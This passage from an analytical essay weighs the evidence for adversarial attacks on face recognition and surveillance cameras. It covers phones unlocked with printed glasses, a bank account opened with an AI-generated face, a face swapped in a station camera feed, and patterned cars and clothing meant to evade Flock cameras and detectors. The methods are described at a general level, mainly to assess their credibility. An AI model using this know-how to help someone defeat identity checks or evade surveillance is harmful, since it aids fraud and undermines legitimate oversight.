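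21CTO's *How Tsinghua Researchers Unlocked 19 Chinese Smartphones in 15 Minutes* reports that the researchers chose 20 phones at various prices, 19 Chinese and one foreign, and enrolled the same person's face on the Chinese ones. A colleague wearing the glasses then unlocked each of those phones within seconds.

The phones were finished products with their own cameras and decision rules, and impersonation is usually the harder goal. If the report is accurate, it is stronger evidence about whole systems than most of the laboratory trials. But the evidence comes from the team's own announcement. The phones all had the same face enrolled, so the result shows how the attack worked across phones, but not how it would work on other people. Several of the phones might also have used recognition software from the same supplier.

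It is also unclear how much the optimisation mattered. 21CTO describes the print as the target's face, especially the eye region. An ordinary photograph of the owner's eyes, attached to the same glasses, might have unlocked some of the phones. Without a test of such a photograph, the demonstration shows that the phones were vulnerable, but not that the attack needed an adversarial pattern. The phones also date from 2021 or earlier, and their makers may have changed the software or cameras since.

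### A bank account and a railway station

More recently, Jake Moore, an adviser at the security company ESET, tested deployed systems. WeLiveSecurity, ESET's news site, described the tests before his talk at a security conference in March 2026.

Moore used AI-generated images and free software to invent a person, then opened a real bank account in that person's name. The bank's identity check accepted the face as genuine. As in Shanghai, the attack did not require the recognition model to mistake one person for another. Moore closed the account and told the bank, which has since blocked the method.

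In the other test, Moore added himself to a face recognition watchlist at a busy London station and walked through the monitored area. Software replaced his face in the camera feed with Tom Cruise's, and the system never flagged him. British police use the same system, according to WeLiveSecurity.

The station test does not show that a passer-by could do the same, because the swap took place in the camera feed, which a passer-by cannot access. Someone with access could also freeze the picture or switch the feed off. WeLiveSecurity's account does not mention a walk with the swap turned off, which would have shown whether the system normally recognised Moore at that spot.

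Both tests involved working systems, but ESET has a commercial interest in the subject and reported the results itself. Neither test used an optimised adversarial pattern.

### A patterned car and eleven models

Bill Swearingen's project noRecognition generates optimised patterns for clothes and cars that are meant to prevent surveillance software from detecting them. At the Def Con security conference in August 2026, Swearingen, a US security specialist, presented a test in which he covered a 2009 Toyota Yaris with a pattern and drove it past a Flock camera. "We proved it was effective," he told TechCrunch, according to TechSpot. A video of the test was still to come.

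According to Bitdefender, the camera still records the patterned car, so a person watching the footage would see it. The claimed failure is in the software that detects objects, logs plates and triggers alerts. To verify this claim, outsiders would need Flock's records of the drive, and of drives by the same car with no wrap and with an ordinary wrap that is equally bold.

Repeated drives matter because the cameras also miss things without an attack. Jalopnik's *How Camouflage Confuses Flock Cameras And Their Detection Algorithms* reports that Flock cameras in Roseville, California, read plates correctly only 29% of the time. At that rate, a camera would probably fail to read a plate on a single drive, with or without a pattern. The figure is not a baseline for the whole test, because detecting a car is easier than reading its plate.

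Most of the project's evidence comes from digital tests. Swearingen ran 31.7 million of them on image files, and Jalopnik reports that his patterns defeated 11 open-source algorithms. Jalopnik infers from this that the patterns can fool Flock cameras, Axon body cameras and devices running Clearview AI, a face search service. This assumes that the patterns transfer from the tested models to the products. The digital tests cannot establish that, though the car test might support it for one camera.

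Even the digital claim is easy to misread. Swearingen told Fast Company Middle East's *AI security cameras are everywhere. Can these garments scramble them all?* that he had beaten every model he had tested, but was still searching for one pattern that worked across many at once. In symbols, with δ as the pattern and f as a model, the difference is between

for every f there is a δ that defeats f, and

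there is one δ that defeats every f.

A person walking through a city can wear only one adversarial pattern at a time and does not know which model each camera runs, so he needs a pattern that works against many models.

*DarkCogswell* (2026), a technical blog post on hamradio.my, lists the 11 models. Five detect people, four detect faces and only two, ArcFace and FaceNet, compare identities. One of the person detectors came from the firmware of commercial surveillance cameras, which makes it a better surrogate than a typical research model. In digital simulation, full-body garments hid the person from that detector in 148 of 240 tests (61.7%). At that rate, the person would escape detection in ten out of ten independent frames less than 1% of the time, though real frames are rarely independent.

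The post also describes a sensible control, in which the project compares each pattern with a plain black garment of the same area. But it treats tests on printed fabric as a separate matter, and cloth folds as people walk. The strongest patterns are not public, because Swearingen does not want camera companies to train on them. This may help them last longer, but it also makes independent testing harder. By the end of August, his crowdfunding campaign had raised more than $130,000, according to Shared Security Podcast's *Could a Pattern on Your Clothing Fool Facial Recognition?*

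### Clothes that hide a person but not a face

The podcast's notes describe person detection and face recognition as different problems, a distinction that reports on adversarial clothing often omit. A pattern on a shirt may stop a detector from finding the wearer's body, but it usually lies outside the face crop, so it cannot change the similarity score. The pattern could still help the wearer avoid recognition if the system looks for faces only where it has first found a person. Many systems search for faces directly, however, and the shirt leaves the wearer's face visible to them.

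Several products on sale in 2026 target object detection. Tuccille, in *Privacy-Minded Fashion Aims To Baffle Facial Recognition*, quotes the Italian company Cap_able's claim that its T-shirt "disrupts object recognition software", which detects small printed oranges instead of the wearer. Cone Magazine's *Opacity Is a Right* reports that the shirt reaches up to 75% "orange confidence" from YOLO. This figure is one detector's confidence score for the presence of an orange. It does not measure how often the wearer escapes detection, and it is unrelated to face matching.

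Other products do target the face. The German company Urban Privacy sells a coat with infrared lights meant to overwhelm cameras, and the US company Reflectacles sells glasses that reflect or block infrared light. Any effect would come from hiding or overexposing the face, not from a pattern computed to mislead a model.

Mozilla Foundation's *Antisurveillance Fashion Privacy Review* describes an independent test in which a journalist set up an Imou consumer security camera to alert her phone when it detected a person. She walked past it first in her own clothes and then in each anti-surveillance product. All the garments from AntiAI Clothing and all four products from Yelo Pomelo prevented the alert. The clothes did not defeat a program that detects body pose.

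The test, which used one wearer and one camera, shows that some garments on sale can affect a real product. It did not include ordinary clothes with equally bold prints, and it did not test the garments against face matching. Tuccille nevertheless cites it as evidence that a garment confused facial recognition software.

The Reflectacles glasses gave the opposite result. They did not stop the person alert, but the journalist's iPhone no longer recognised her, and a colleague's Windows login failed too. Those logins use infrared cameras, so the result may not carry over to a street camera in daylight.

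Face recognition vendors dispute the sellers' claims. Biometric Update's *Designers take on facial recognition with adversarial fashion* reports that one vendor, NtechLab, said its technology worked despite Cap_able's clothes. Both companies have a commercial interest in their claims. Schneier (2026), in *Adversarial Clothing Designed to Fool Facial Recognition Systems*, worries that the products are mostly "security theater" and notes that a garment that passes a test today may fail after the next software update.

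### What the absence of reports means

None of the court cases, police accounts or incident records above describes a crime in which someone used an optimised adversarial pattern to defeat a face recognition system. The confirmed frauds used stolen photographs, animated or swapped faces, and altered enrolment records. A tool sold to criminals may have contained some optimisation without its buyers or the courts knowing.

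How much this absence reveals depends on how likely an attack is to leave a record. Suppose n attacks have taken place and each has an independent chance q of becoming publicly known. The probability that none becomes known is about

e^(−nq),

which falls below 5% when nq exceeds 3. The absence of reports is therefore evidence against more than about 3/q attacks. If one bank fraud in ten leads to a public account of the method, it suggests that there have been no more than about 30 frauds using adversarial patterns. If only one successful dodge in 10,000 becomes known, there could have been 30,000.

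The second value of q is a guess, but it should be far lower than the first. A bank customer notices missing money and complains, but when a wanted man evades the system, there is no alert and he has no reason to report it. The incident record is therefore much better evidence that adversarial patterns are rare in financial fraud than that they are rare on streets.

Operators could find some of these failures but seldom publish them. Petrelli and colleagues found that public reports on real uses of commercial systems are "very rare". They cite a 2022 police study in London in which a known group of people walked past cameras on a sunny day and the system identified 89% of them. It missed the rest despite the good conditions. In an operator's log, a person who used an adversarial pattern to evade recognition would look the same as one of these ordinary misses.

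Such a study could measure dodging directly if some volunteers wore adversarial patterns and others wore ordinary coverings of the same size. Researchers have run small trials of this kind on a commercial camera, but police forces and border agencies have the working systems, the thresholds and the logs.
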